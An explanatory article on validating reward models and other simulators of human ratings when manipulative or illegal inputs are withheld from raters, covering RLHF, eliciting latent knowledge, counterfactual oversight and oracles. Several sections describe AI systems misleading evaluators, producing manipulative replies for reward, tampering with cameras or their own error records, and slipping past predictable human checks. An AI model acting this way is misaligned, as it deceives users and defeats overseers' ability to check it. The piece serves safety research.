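# Validating simulators of human judgment on inputs withheld from people

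## Models that predict human ratings, and the inputs people are not shown

A simulator of human judgment is a model that predicts how a person would rate an input, what they would choose after seeing it, or how it would change their beliefs. The input is usually a text, such as a chatbot's reply or a political message. AI developers build simulators because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and training a chatbot takes far more of them than people can supply. Social scientists have also begun to use simulators, for example to study how opinions shift in an online debate without recruiting people to take part.

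Researchers usually test a simulator by comparing its predictions with human ratings. They can do this only for *permitted inputs*, the ones they are willing and allowed to show to raters. Raters never see *withheld inputs*, such as a message written to manipulate its reader or imagery that is illegal to view. A simulator will still produce predictions for withheld inputs, and these can matter. A chatbot in training may well write manipulative text, and the simulator's score then helps determine whether it writes more.

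### From ratings to a reward model

The most common simulator is the reward model, which is trained on human ratings or comparisons. Developers use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting chatbots to people's preferences.

Before training a model to predict human ratings, a developer has to collect them. The developer writes instructions, hires raters (often through a data vendor) and shows each of them a prompt with two replies. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters can score one reply alone, say from 1 to 5, or compare two. A five-point comparison scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points with no middle, so raters had to choose. Most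 developers train on comparisons and keep only which reply won, not by how much. The winning reply may still be bad, because it only has to be better than the other one. Even a small contract costs about $500,000, and the developer often throws out a good part of the early batches.

To turn wins into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each reply a number, r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

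P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each 50%. Suppose a user asks how to cancel a subscription. Reply A lists the steps, and reply B lists the same steps after two sentences about how much the team will miss the user. A half-trained reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1 and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the formula gives A 1/1.37, or 73%.

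If the rater picks A, the training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice: −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of comparisons. Surprising ratings affect the scores most, because the push on the gap between the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected reply, which is 0.27 if the rater picks A and 0.73 if the rater picks B.

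Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Developers can therefore check the model's prediction of which of two replies raters will prefer, but they can't check a score of 1.5 against a single rating, because it isn't a grade on a fixed scale. Where raters have given grades instead, developers can fit a model to the grades directly by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual grades.

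Either way, a single number combines many factors. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on the same material, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among them, along with the rater's culture and the interface used for the rating.

### Model judges and simulated targets

Developers can also skip the fitting and give a general-purpose language model the text, a rubric and an instruction to grade it, then use its answer in place of a person's. This is a model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" in most of the literature. Model judges overlap with reward models. Liu and colleagues separate reward models that output only a number from "generative" ones that write a critique first, and the generative kind is more or less a judge with extra training. A judge is a simulator if its task is to estimate how people would judge something, such as whether readers would find a reply condescending.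 Checking arithmetic doesn't qualify, because a sum has the same right answer whoever looks at it.

A simulated target of persuasion stands in for a person whom a persuader is trying to convince, and it predicts how that person's belief will change. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, first measured this change in people. They asked participants to rate their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100, had the language model GPT-5 argue the other side, typically for four turns, and then asked for the rating again. Movement toward GPT-5's side counts as positive, so going from 30 to 45 after hearing the case in favour is a change of +15, and going from 80 to 70 after hearing the case against is a change of +10. A simulated target has to produce the same kind of number.

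The simplest target is a language model instructed to play a person. Moore and colleagues built a more structured target with a small network of linked beliefs, in which, for example, "short-form feeds reduce attention span" supports "social media are making people stupid". A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate claims and marks which beliefs each claim bears on. A fixed rule then raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, and a language model writes the target's reply.

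One reason for the extra machinery is that plain language models can behave very strangely as targets. In a dialogue about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments left the plain target's belief at 3%, while a persuader that only restated its position every turn brought it to 92%. Moore and colleagues chose this as a bad case, but the plain target also moved more under restatement than under argument on average. They did not test the restating persuader on people, though it would be odd if people responded that way.

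### Ordinary validation

Validating a simulator is ordinarily simple. Researchers collect new human ratings of held-out inputs, which were not used in training, and run the simulator on the same inputs. The error rate is the share of inputs on which the simulator and the human ratings disagree. For ratings on a scale, such as grades or belief changes, researchers measure error as the average gap in points.

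How often reward models agree with people varies a lot by subject. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices and found agreement ranging from 57% of pairs (the weaker model on coding) to 88% (the stronger model on mathematics). Random guessing would give 50%. The test excluded pairs in which people saw no clear winner. The mathematics figure is based on 120 pairs, so its margin of error is about six points either way.

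Published accuracy figures do not always measure agreement with people. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models, mostly on prompts that real users had written and no earlier benchmark had used. The models had to pick the one right reply out of four, and the best model averaged 84.1% across six domains. Programs, model judges and manual checks established which reply was right, which mostly meant correct, on topic or properly compliant. A reward model could score well on this test and still predict raters' preferences poorly.

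Some of the error also comes from the ratings. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model gave the higher score to the reply the human had rejected in 26% of pairs, even though the dataset was part of its training data. A separate language model often agreed with the reward model in these cases, and Revel and colleagues attributed part of the 26% to ambiguous or noisy entries. People also disagree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, a model judge matched human labels 86.7% of the time and pairs of humans matched each other 88.9% of the time, which leaves the judge little room to improve. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among humans as the practical ceiling for any automatic scorer on subjective tasks, though its own judge did much worse, with correlations to the raters' average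 of 0.58 for image generation and below 0.2 for two writing tasks.

A good overall score can also hide failure on a rare kind of input. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could replace human judges in checking BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. The model validators agreed with the human majority on about 94 to 95% of pairs, slightly better than a panel of five people. But the check was meant to find the 5.5% of pairs with a doubtful official label, and a panel of three models caught only about one in nine of those. Because such pairs were rare, a validator could score well by accepting the official label nearly every time. Withheld inputs are typically rare too, and they have no human majority that could reveal the misses.

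### Why researchers withhold an input

Researchers keep inputs from raters for three different reasons: the input harms the rater, it corrupts the rating, or the law forbids showing it.

Rating some inputs can harm the rater. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on content moderators and on red-teamers, who provoke AI systems into harmful output in order to test them. In one survey of 188 moderators, 93.1% had moderate to severe persistent distress, and distress was greater among those who saw distressing material more often. Red-teamers have reported nightmares, guilt and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, although those in an Anthropic study felt positively about the work. *Locating Risk* (2025) also lists shifts in workers' belief systems among the documented effects. This evidence comes from people who handle such material for a living,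 so it reveals little about the effect on a volunteer who reads one manipulative message. With manipulation, the worry is instead that the rater will leave with a false belief or act on it. Some researchers accept that risk. In the experiment behind *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people talked with chatbots that pursued a hidden incentive in four of six conditions. Across all six conditions, including the controls, participants' beliefs moved by an average of 15.8 points, regardless of direction. Which inputs are withheld is therefore partly a decision, and research ethics has rules for making it.

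A manipulative message can corrupt the rating it receives. Manipulation influences people by bypassing or weakening their reasoning, unlike persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence. If the manipulation succeeds, the rater may call the message helpful because it succeeded. The rating then records the rater's reaction, which can be quite different from their considered judgment, the verdict they would give if they were informed, undisturbed and had time to think.

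The damage may spread to ratings of other inputs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained distressing work changes what raters reward, and that raters under the same conditions shift in the same direction. To use invented figures for the earlier example of two subscription replies, rested raters might choose A 73% of the time, but only 37% of the time after weeks on distressing material. If half the ratings come from each state, A wins 55% of comparisons in the data. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only make the 55% estimate more precise, and the reward model would learn it as the preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data on it yet.

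Child sexual abuse imagery, which Pendse and colleagues mention among the possible outputs of generative models, is the clearest example of material that the law prevents developers from showing to raters. Most countries make possessing it a crime, even if a developer finds resilient raters who consent to see it.

The reasons for withholding inputs often overlap, but it is useful to distinguish them because they affect what evidence is available. A photograph of a massacre can harm the person who rates it and still receive an accurate rating, so any existing rating is worth having. A rating may be worth much less if the input successfully manipulated the rater, even if the rater gave it willingly. For illegal material, people with legal authority to view it may have made sound judgments that the developer cannot use freely.

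Text that people may read but cannot assess is a separate problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, evaluators accepted the models' wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination on ICLR Blogposts, attributes much of this to bugs in the training set-up. The effect did not appear when the bugs were fixed in one of the experiments, though the re-examination accepts the general point that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Even if the original numbers were sound, the inputs were harmless to show, and people without a time limit had already established the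 right answers to the passage questions.

Raters may also have no opinion to report. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. More time, more expertise or a better question can help with such inputs, but none of these makes it safe or lawful to show people a withheld input.

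### A running example

In this invented example, a company has 100,000 chatbot replies and a simulator that predicts whether a rater would approve of each one. The company sorts the replies into tiers by severity, meaning how strongly they manipulate the reader. Raters may see tiers 0, 1 and 2, and the company has collected enough fresh ratings in each to treat the simulator's error rates there as exact. It withholds all more severe replies from raters.

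| Replies | Number | Share of all replies | Simulator error | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | 70,000 | 70% | 3% | 2,100 |
| Tier 1 | 20,000 | 20% | 8% | 1,600 |
| Tier 2 | 8,000 | 8% | 15% | 1,200 |
| All permitted | 98,000 | 98% | 5% | 4,900 |
| Withheld | 2,000 | 2% | unknown | unknown |

The simulator is wrong on 4,900 of the 98,000 permitted replies, or 5%. That average mostly reflects tier 0, which holds five of every seven permitted replies. In tier 2, the simulator is wrong 15% of the time. For the 2,000 withheld replies, the company has the simulator's predictions but no human ratings to compare them with.

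## What counts as a correct prediction when the input changes the rater

Even if the company in the running example obtained ratings for its 2,000 withheld replies, it would have to decide whether those ratings were the right thing to predict. A simulator could aim at any of three targets:

- The reaction is the rating a person would in fact give after seeing the input. What the person would choose or come to believe also counts as a reaction.
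- The considered judgment is the same person's informed, undisturbed and unhurried verdict.
- The rating of a description comes from someone who reads an account of the input and never sees the input itself.

The three targets are probably close for most replies, but they can differ. In a hypothetical case, a user asks how to cancel a subscription, and the chatbot answers with a message that makes every reader rate it 10 out of 10, though they would all rate it 2 if someone told them how it works. The reaction is 10 and the considered judgment is 2. The third target depends on how the message is described. "A friendly message about why many users stay" might get a 7, while "a message that wins a 10 from everyone except those who know how it works" would presumably get something near 2.

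Which prediction is correct depends on what the company wants it for. A safety team measuring how dangerous the message is needs the 10. If the simulator predicted 2, the team would conclude that readers dislike the message and that it can do little harm. As a training reward, however, the 10 is harmful because it pushes the chatbot to send more messages of this kind, so the reward should be the 2. The safety team also needs the 2, because an excellent honest answer would get a 10 as well, and the eight-point drop is what reveals the manipulation. Recognising manipulation is a different skill from predicting its effect.

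The choice of target can also change the error rate. Suppose readers would approve of all 2,000 withheld replies, none of them would still approve after an explanation, and the simulator predicts approval every time. If the target is readers' reactions, the simulator makes no mistakes on these replies, and its error rate over all 100,000 is 4.9%. If the target is their considered judgments, it is wrong on all 2,000, and the overall rate is 6.9%. The second figure assumes that the simulator would still make 4,900 mistakes on the permitted replies. The company doesn't know this either, because it collected only raters' reactions to those replies, not their considered judgments.

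### Why accurate reactions do not make training safe

It is tempting to think that a reward model does harm only where it predicts ratings badly. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued the opposite: an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. Tyre and Wentworth (2023), in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, debate that claim at length. A milder version is enough here, and it needs five premises:

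1. The simulator predicts, without error, the rating people would give to any output.
2. Training makes the chatbot more likely to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings.
3. Some outputs get high ratings because they mislead or manipulate the rater, whose considered judgment of them would be low.
4. Some of these outputs get higher ratings than the best honest output available.
5. Training is able to find them.

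It follows that training makes the chatbot more manipulative, although the simulator never makes a mistake.

Premise 1 is an assumption made for the sake of discussion, and premise 2 just describes training on a reward. Premise 3 is hard to deny, since people's ratings go wrong in predictable ways even when nobody is trying to fool them. In Wentworth's example, a theme park visitor spends 95% of the day in queues, but the queues make up perhaps 30% of the visitor's memory of the day. A better simulator of this visitor's ratings would reproduce the mistake more accurately.

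Premise 4 is less certain. If plain instructions for cancelling the subscription also got a 10, training would not favor the manipulative message. The premise is most plausible where the honest answer is disappointing or nobody has a good answer. Premise 5 depends on how extensively training searches.

Tyre objects that a model might learn something better than the ratings it was trained on. After enough examples in which stabbing and shooting people get terrible ratings, it might come to avoid violating people's bodies in general. Wentworth replies that wherever high ratings and good outcomes differ during training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward. They disagree about what a model learns to pursue. The five premises support a narrower conclusion about which outputs training rewards, and that conclusion holds even if Tyre is right.

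The obvious remedy is to predict considered judgments instead. To do that, a developer needs some way of finding out what they are.

### Giving raters more time

Giving raters more time seems the simplest way to improve their ratings. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge an AI's answers when they have time to check them. The questions had known answers, and nobody had trained the AI to deceive.

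In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants guessed alone, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question. The researchers had obtained the chatbot's answers beforehand, and three of the four were right.

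Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the chatbot. Copying the chatbot's original answers would have given them 75%. Their odds on the chatbot's answer rose even when it was wrong, by a factor of about 2.2, compared with about 4.5 when it was right.

The second study allowed much more checking. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. They knew that the answers were mostly but not always correct. One group also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, so neither did better than they would have by accepting every GPT-4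 answer.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the study, which paid a $15 bonus for every correct answer. Research that leads people toward the truth should on average lower their confidence in a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. Another possibility is that GPT-4 tended to go wrong on questions where the material online is misleading too.

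Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. Their scores averaged 73% but varied much more, and two people scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held good researchers back. Recchia and colleagues (2026) also caution, in the published version of the paper, that their results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested.

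Ratings can be systematically wrong without any manipulation. A perfect simulator of these freelancers would score GPT-4's wrong answers too highly, and even higher if it predicted the ratings they gave after doing research. Asking raters again days later and training a simulator on their delayed answers may help with impressions that fade. But raters don't learn what their search missed just by waiting, and someone manipulated by a message starts deliberating with the beliefs it left them with.

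### Telling raters what the input does

Information may help participants more than time does. In the first study, half of the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they were more accurate on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result is promising but tentative.

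In the thought experiment, readers lower their rating from 10 to 2 because someone tells them how the message works. In practice, someone has to find that out first. An AI may represent facts about its own output that no person has noticed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, is about how to get the AI to report them.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery, and a camera films the diamond. One model, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief replace it with a fake, and others tamper with the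 camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

To predict such footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the theft or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers truthfully in complicated ones.

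Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts into words what the predictor represents, so it reports that the diamond is gone. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage, so it reports that the diamond is there. In the simple cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the data rules out the human simulator, not that training would necessarily produce it. If people make mistakes in the training data, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

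The company has the same problem with its simulator. Suppose it trains one simulator to predict raters' reactions to every reply and another to predict their considered judgments. If reactions match considered judgments on the 98,000 permitted replies, both simulators can show the same 5% error on those replies. They differ only on the 2,000 replies that nobody rates. In this setting, the simulator that predicts reactions (the human simulator) isn't malfunctioning, since a reward model is trained to predict what people would say after seeing something.

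Better training data can rule out some reporters that imitate a human observer, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tampers with the camera and then labels the footage truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the tampering, so a reporter that imitates this observer gives wrong answers and training penalises it. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred would pass, but it would still fail when the AI finds a weakness that no person would have thought of.

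In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better training methods and received 197 proposals, of which 32 won. *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to all the main types of proposal. One winning idea considers a series of thefts in which a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. The thief is faster each time, until the screen goes up between two frames and leaves no trace in the footage. The human simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", although the theft is almost the same as the previous one. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. But if the predictor stores its picture of the world as something like sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what that state represents, so an honest reporter's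 answers would have to jump too.

Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can construct a plausible failure, so their counterexamples don't show how often these methods would fail in practice. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) take an experimental approach. They label each training example with a description of how good its evaluator is. When they use the model, they give it a label that never appeared in training, which asks for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would reward.

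In one test, a small language model judged whether a user's one-digit addition was correct. Training rewarded it for agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong, and some models were also given a label showing how much the evaluator liked agreement. Models trained without labels wrongly agreed with the user in 47.9% of test cases. Models trained with labels did so in 21.6% of cases when the test label described an evaluator who gave no credit for mere agreement. That second figure is an average over nine training runs, three of which did not remove the original model's tendency to agree. Harris and colleagues could identify the failed runs because sums have known answers, which a company using the same method on withheld replies would not have.

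### Correcting for what raters believed

A rating based on a false belief can still be useful if the developer knows what the rater believed. In an early experiment, an evaluator gave a robot hand positive feedback for moving in front of a ball, believing that the hand had grasped it. Ordinary training attributes the feedback to what the robot did, so the robot learns to hover. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing it to what the evaluator believed had happened, so that the robot learns that grasping is good and gets no reward for hovering.

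The same method can recover the 2 in the thought experiment. Suppose raters score a message by adding up the value of everything they believe it contains. They believe the subscription message contains only useful advice and rate it 10, so the advice is worth 10. They find the same advice and some clumsy emotional pressure in a permitted message and rate it 2, so the pressure is worth −8. If the subscription message actually contains the same advice and the same pressure, but hides the pressure well, its value is 10 − 8 = 2, and we can calculate this without anyone reading the message knowing how it works.

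The calculation fails if raters never notice pressure in any message, because their ratings are then compatible with any value for it. Lang and Forré analyse when this kind of ambiguity disappears. In the simple additive case, it disappears once raters' beliefs vary enough to determine the value of everything the new message actually contains. Ratings still could not determine the value of a form of manipulation unlike anything raters have noticed.

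The developer also needs to know what the raters believed and what the message actually contains. Lang and Forré relax the first requirement by allowing an inexact belief model, as long as it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. Their work is theoretical, however, and the developer would have to predict the raters' beliefs as well as their ratings for a withheld message.

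Raters' beliefs affect their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people to think differently about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. This can mislead training. For example, a rater might prefer that an agent take a risky route, wrongly assuming that it will handle the rest of the route perfectly.

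### Rating a description instead

Raters can usually read a description of a withheld message safely, so the company can collect real ratings of descriptions and validate a simulator against them in the ordinary way, which it can't do for the other two targets. But this only validates predictions about descriptions, and the 7 and the 2 in the thought experiment were both ratings of the same message. Someone must also already understand how the message works to write the description that gets a 2. A person who has read the message may have fallen for it, and a model trained to please raters may describe it too favorably.

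Tyre suggests having people score descriptions of outcomes without feeding the scores back to whatever wrote the descriptions, which would remove the writer's incentive to deceive. Tyre then notes that the problem would recur at a later stage, because developers would use the scores to build a reward model, and an AI trained on that model could learn to exploit its mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues propose a similar separation for judging possible futures. The person who evaluates a future should not live in it, so an AI can't improve its score by manipulating the people who do into being satisfied. But the evaluator may want different things from the people affected. For instance, an evaluator who dislikes subscriptions might give a low rating to an honest message that persuaded a user to stay subscribed.

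### When deliberation itself can be steered

Every remedy so far assumes that a manipulator can't change the person's considered judgment. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips, that leads a viewer to conclude five years later, after careful thought, that making paperclips is a wonderful use of a life. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to the viewer, before or after, so neither time nor reflection reveals the manipulation.

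Their tentative answer is to consider the other advertisements the viewer could just as easily have seen. Almost all the resulting versions of the viewer would think the paperclip plan was bad, and their average view would outweigh the view of the one version who saw the advertisement the marketer chose. This works because successful manipulation is rare unless somebody selects for it.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a case where averaging fails. If people stayed sane only in roughly the air they are used to, and slowly lost their minds in most other mixtures of gases, an average over many possible atmospheres would favour the conclusions of people who had gone mad. They suggest giving more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to, so someone has to decide which conditions count as normal before taking the average.

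Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that there may be no right answer. In one of their examples, an AI can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants it never to do this, even if he comes to believe them. If he did come to believe them, he would want it always to do this, even if he later stopped believing. Each version of Bob can be clear, consistent and aware of what the AI is doing.

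If the AI scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time, it loses 100 points for the first exposure and gains 100 for each later one. Three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over any period longer than two steps the AI does best by converting him. Scoring everything by Bob's initial view prevents this, but if Bob were already a believer at the start, the AI would feed him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. All of them either permit influence that seems wrong or are so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations.

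We can't discount the believing Bob just because the AI made him that way. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe an influence most people would welcome, so the judgment that the AI wronged Bob must come from outside the model.

Considered judgment is still a usable target in many cases. All readers of the subscription message give it a 2 once they know how it works, and it would be perverse to insist on the 10 because a cleverer explanation might persuade them to return to it. The company could test for such agreement on permitted replies by informing raters in several ways and checking whether they reach the same verdict. If they don't, the company has to decide whose judgment counts before it can call any prediction right or wrong.

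## Random checks by humans, and what refusal takes away

Once the company has decided which judgment its simulator should predict, it has to measure how often the predictions are wrong. It can't afford human ratings of all 100,000 replies, but a small random sample is enough to estimate the error rate over all of them. This works only if people rate every reply in the sample, but nobody rates the withheld replies.

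### A human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, one of the three people behind the vault example, has proposed making random checks a permanent part of an AI system. Christiano calls the arrangement a human "in the counterfactual loop". Whenever the system needs a human judgment, it does the following:

1. It flips a biased coin that rarely comes up heads. Christiano's example probability is 0.001%, or one case in 100,000.
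2. If the coin comes up heads, the system consults a person, who may answer long after the system has acted.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.

The rare consultations give the system something definite to predict, and they supply training data. They also keep the human overseers in practice.

Random checks can test predictions of considered judgments as well as predictions of reactions, because people judge so few cases that they can judge each one well. The company could never explain to raters how each of 100,000 replies works and then give them a week to think, but it might manage this for 1,000.

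Christiano argues that any failure of such a system must come either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the person would have made anyway. In an online reply, Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepts this but expects predictions to fail at the most critical moments. For example, suppose a person can look into ten barrels but an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The person finds this mistake ridiculous, although it was a reasonable guess after nine barrels of red balls.

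Yudkowsky also worries about rare objections. If a person would raise an important objection about once every hundred rounds, "no objection" is the best guess in each round, but an AI that acts on that guess for a hundred rounds never takes the objection into account.

### Why the coin must be unpredictable

The inputs a model receives in use may differ from the ones people rated for its training. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano suggests having the model process each input before deciding whether a person will label it. If the model can't predict that decision, the checked inputs are a random subset of everything it handles, so they can't differ from the unchecked ones in any way it could detect. A model that does well on the checked inputs must then do well on the rest, apart from sampling error.

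A predictable rule gives no such guarantee. If the company checked only replies sent on weekdays, the simulator could do badly on whatever people ask about at weekends, and the checks would never reveal it. This could happen even if the simulator weren't deceptive. Christiano doubts that researchers will ever really need a cryptographically secure coin, and expects less demanding precautions to be enough in most cases.

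Refusing to show certain replies to raters also makes the checks predictable, because it is clear from the text of a severely manipulative reply that no human will check it. Training then does not correct the simulator's mistakes on such replies, so its accuracy on them depends entirely on how well it generalises from milder ones.

Even without any refusals, the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. At Christiano's checking rate of 0.001%, the company would expect one check in its 100,000 replies, and one check of a withheld reply in every five million replies.

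### Counterfactual oracles

Stuart Armstrong arrived at a similar design while trying to solve a different problem, which is that predictions can influence what they predict. If an AI forecasts that a stock will rise and investors believe it, they may bid the price up and make the forecast correct. Rewarding the AI for accuracy then rewards it for influencing people.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions but earns a reward only in rare "erasure" events. In an erasure event, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

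R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true outcome, S is a score for accuracy, and I is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. With a score such as −(F − o)², the oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why self-fulfilling answers no longer pay: the world that the answer can influence has no effect on the reward.

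Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. A company made its baseline profit if nobody read the prediction, and 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the prediction if people did. The network's error fell to zero on erased questions but not on the ones people read. For a company with a baseline of 6, it learned to predict 6, but the profit would be 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people read that prediction. A network trained on the questions people read would instead drift towards 10.5, where the prediction equals the resulting profit (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5).

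A simulator could have the same problem if raters saw its predicted rating before giving their own, but the company can easily hide the prediction from them.

Wei Dai connects the two proposals in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In machine-learning terms, an erasure event is the random selection of a case for training. The model keeps learning while in use, and its output must not influence the labels it learns from. Dai adds that people may look at the question to produce the label.

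The oracle design protects people from the AI's answer, but a simulator's answer is only a predicted rating, which is harmless to read. The danger is in the question, which is the withheld, manipulative reply itself, and the design can't spare raters from reading it.

Dai also lists problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved:

- The inputs may change over time. Continued training lets the model adjust, but it may perform badly, even harmfully, in the meantime.
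- The model may conclude that it is living in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation will at some point alter its training signal. It may then give answers that suit them.
- It may predict that a hostile AI or government will take control of its training signal, and give answers that help them.
- If it can't predict people exactly, its approximation may behave like a person with different values.
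- Training may produce a model that pursues something other than a low error on the current question.

Approximation is a concern for a reward model that scores chatbot replies, because a simulator that predicts people well on average may still be wrong about which messages sway them. Simulated worlds are hardly a concern for such a model.

Dai at first underestimated the last problem, arguing that comparing a stored answer with an independently produced label gives the model no way to cheat. The researcher Alex Turner objected that the comparison is a physical process, which a capable enough model could tamper with. Dai came to agree that a model aiming for a low *recorded* error would behave just like one aiming for a low *actual* error until it had a chance to tamper, so people can't use earlier checks to tell the two apart.

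### Estimating the error rate from a few checks

To turn checks into an error rate, let p be the probability that someone checks a given input. The inverse-probability estimate adds up the errors that the checks find and counts each one 1/p times:

estimated number of errors = sum of 1/p over all checked inputs where the simulator was wrong

If an error has a 1% chance of being found, it counts as 100 errors when it is found. On average it therefore adds the correct amount, 1% × 100 = 1, however good or bad the simulator is.

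If the company checks a random 1% of its replies, it will check about 1,000: 700 in tier 0, 200 in tier 1, 80 in tier 2 and 20 among the withheld replies. At the known error rates, the checks of permitted replies should find about 21 + 16 + 12 = 49 errors. Multiplying by 100 gives 4,900, the true number of errors among permitted replies. The 20 checks of withheld replies would let the company estimate the remaining errors in the same way.

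The probabilities needn't be equal, as long as the researcher knows them. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used this method to check a language model that had assessed 4,879 documents for names, racial descriptions and other identifying details, before and after redaction. Each short document had about a 3.84% chance of human review and each long one about 0.715%, so a reviewed short document stands for 26 documents and a reviewed long one for 140. The random draws selected 103 documents for a person to read.

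The same weighting can correct the predictions themselves. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each prediction with

prediction + (c / p) × (human rating − prediction)

where c is 1 if a person checked the input and 0 otherwise. Suppose the simulator predicts approval (1) for 100 replies, raters would in fact disapprove (0) of all of them, and the company checks one at random. The 99 unchecked replies keep their value of 1. The checked one becomes 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99. The values add up to zero, which is the correct number of approvals. A value of −99 makes no sense for a single reply, but the total is right on average.

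Using uncorrected predictions can be misleading even when they are fairly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a regression on uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

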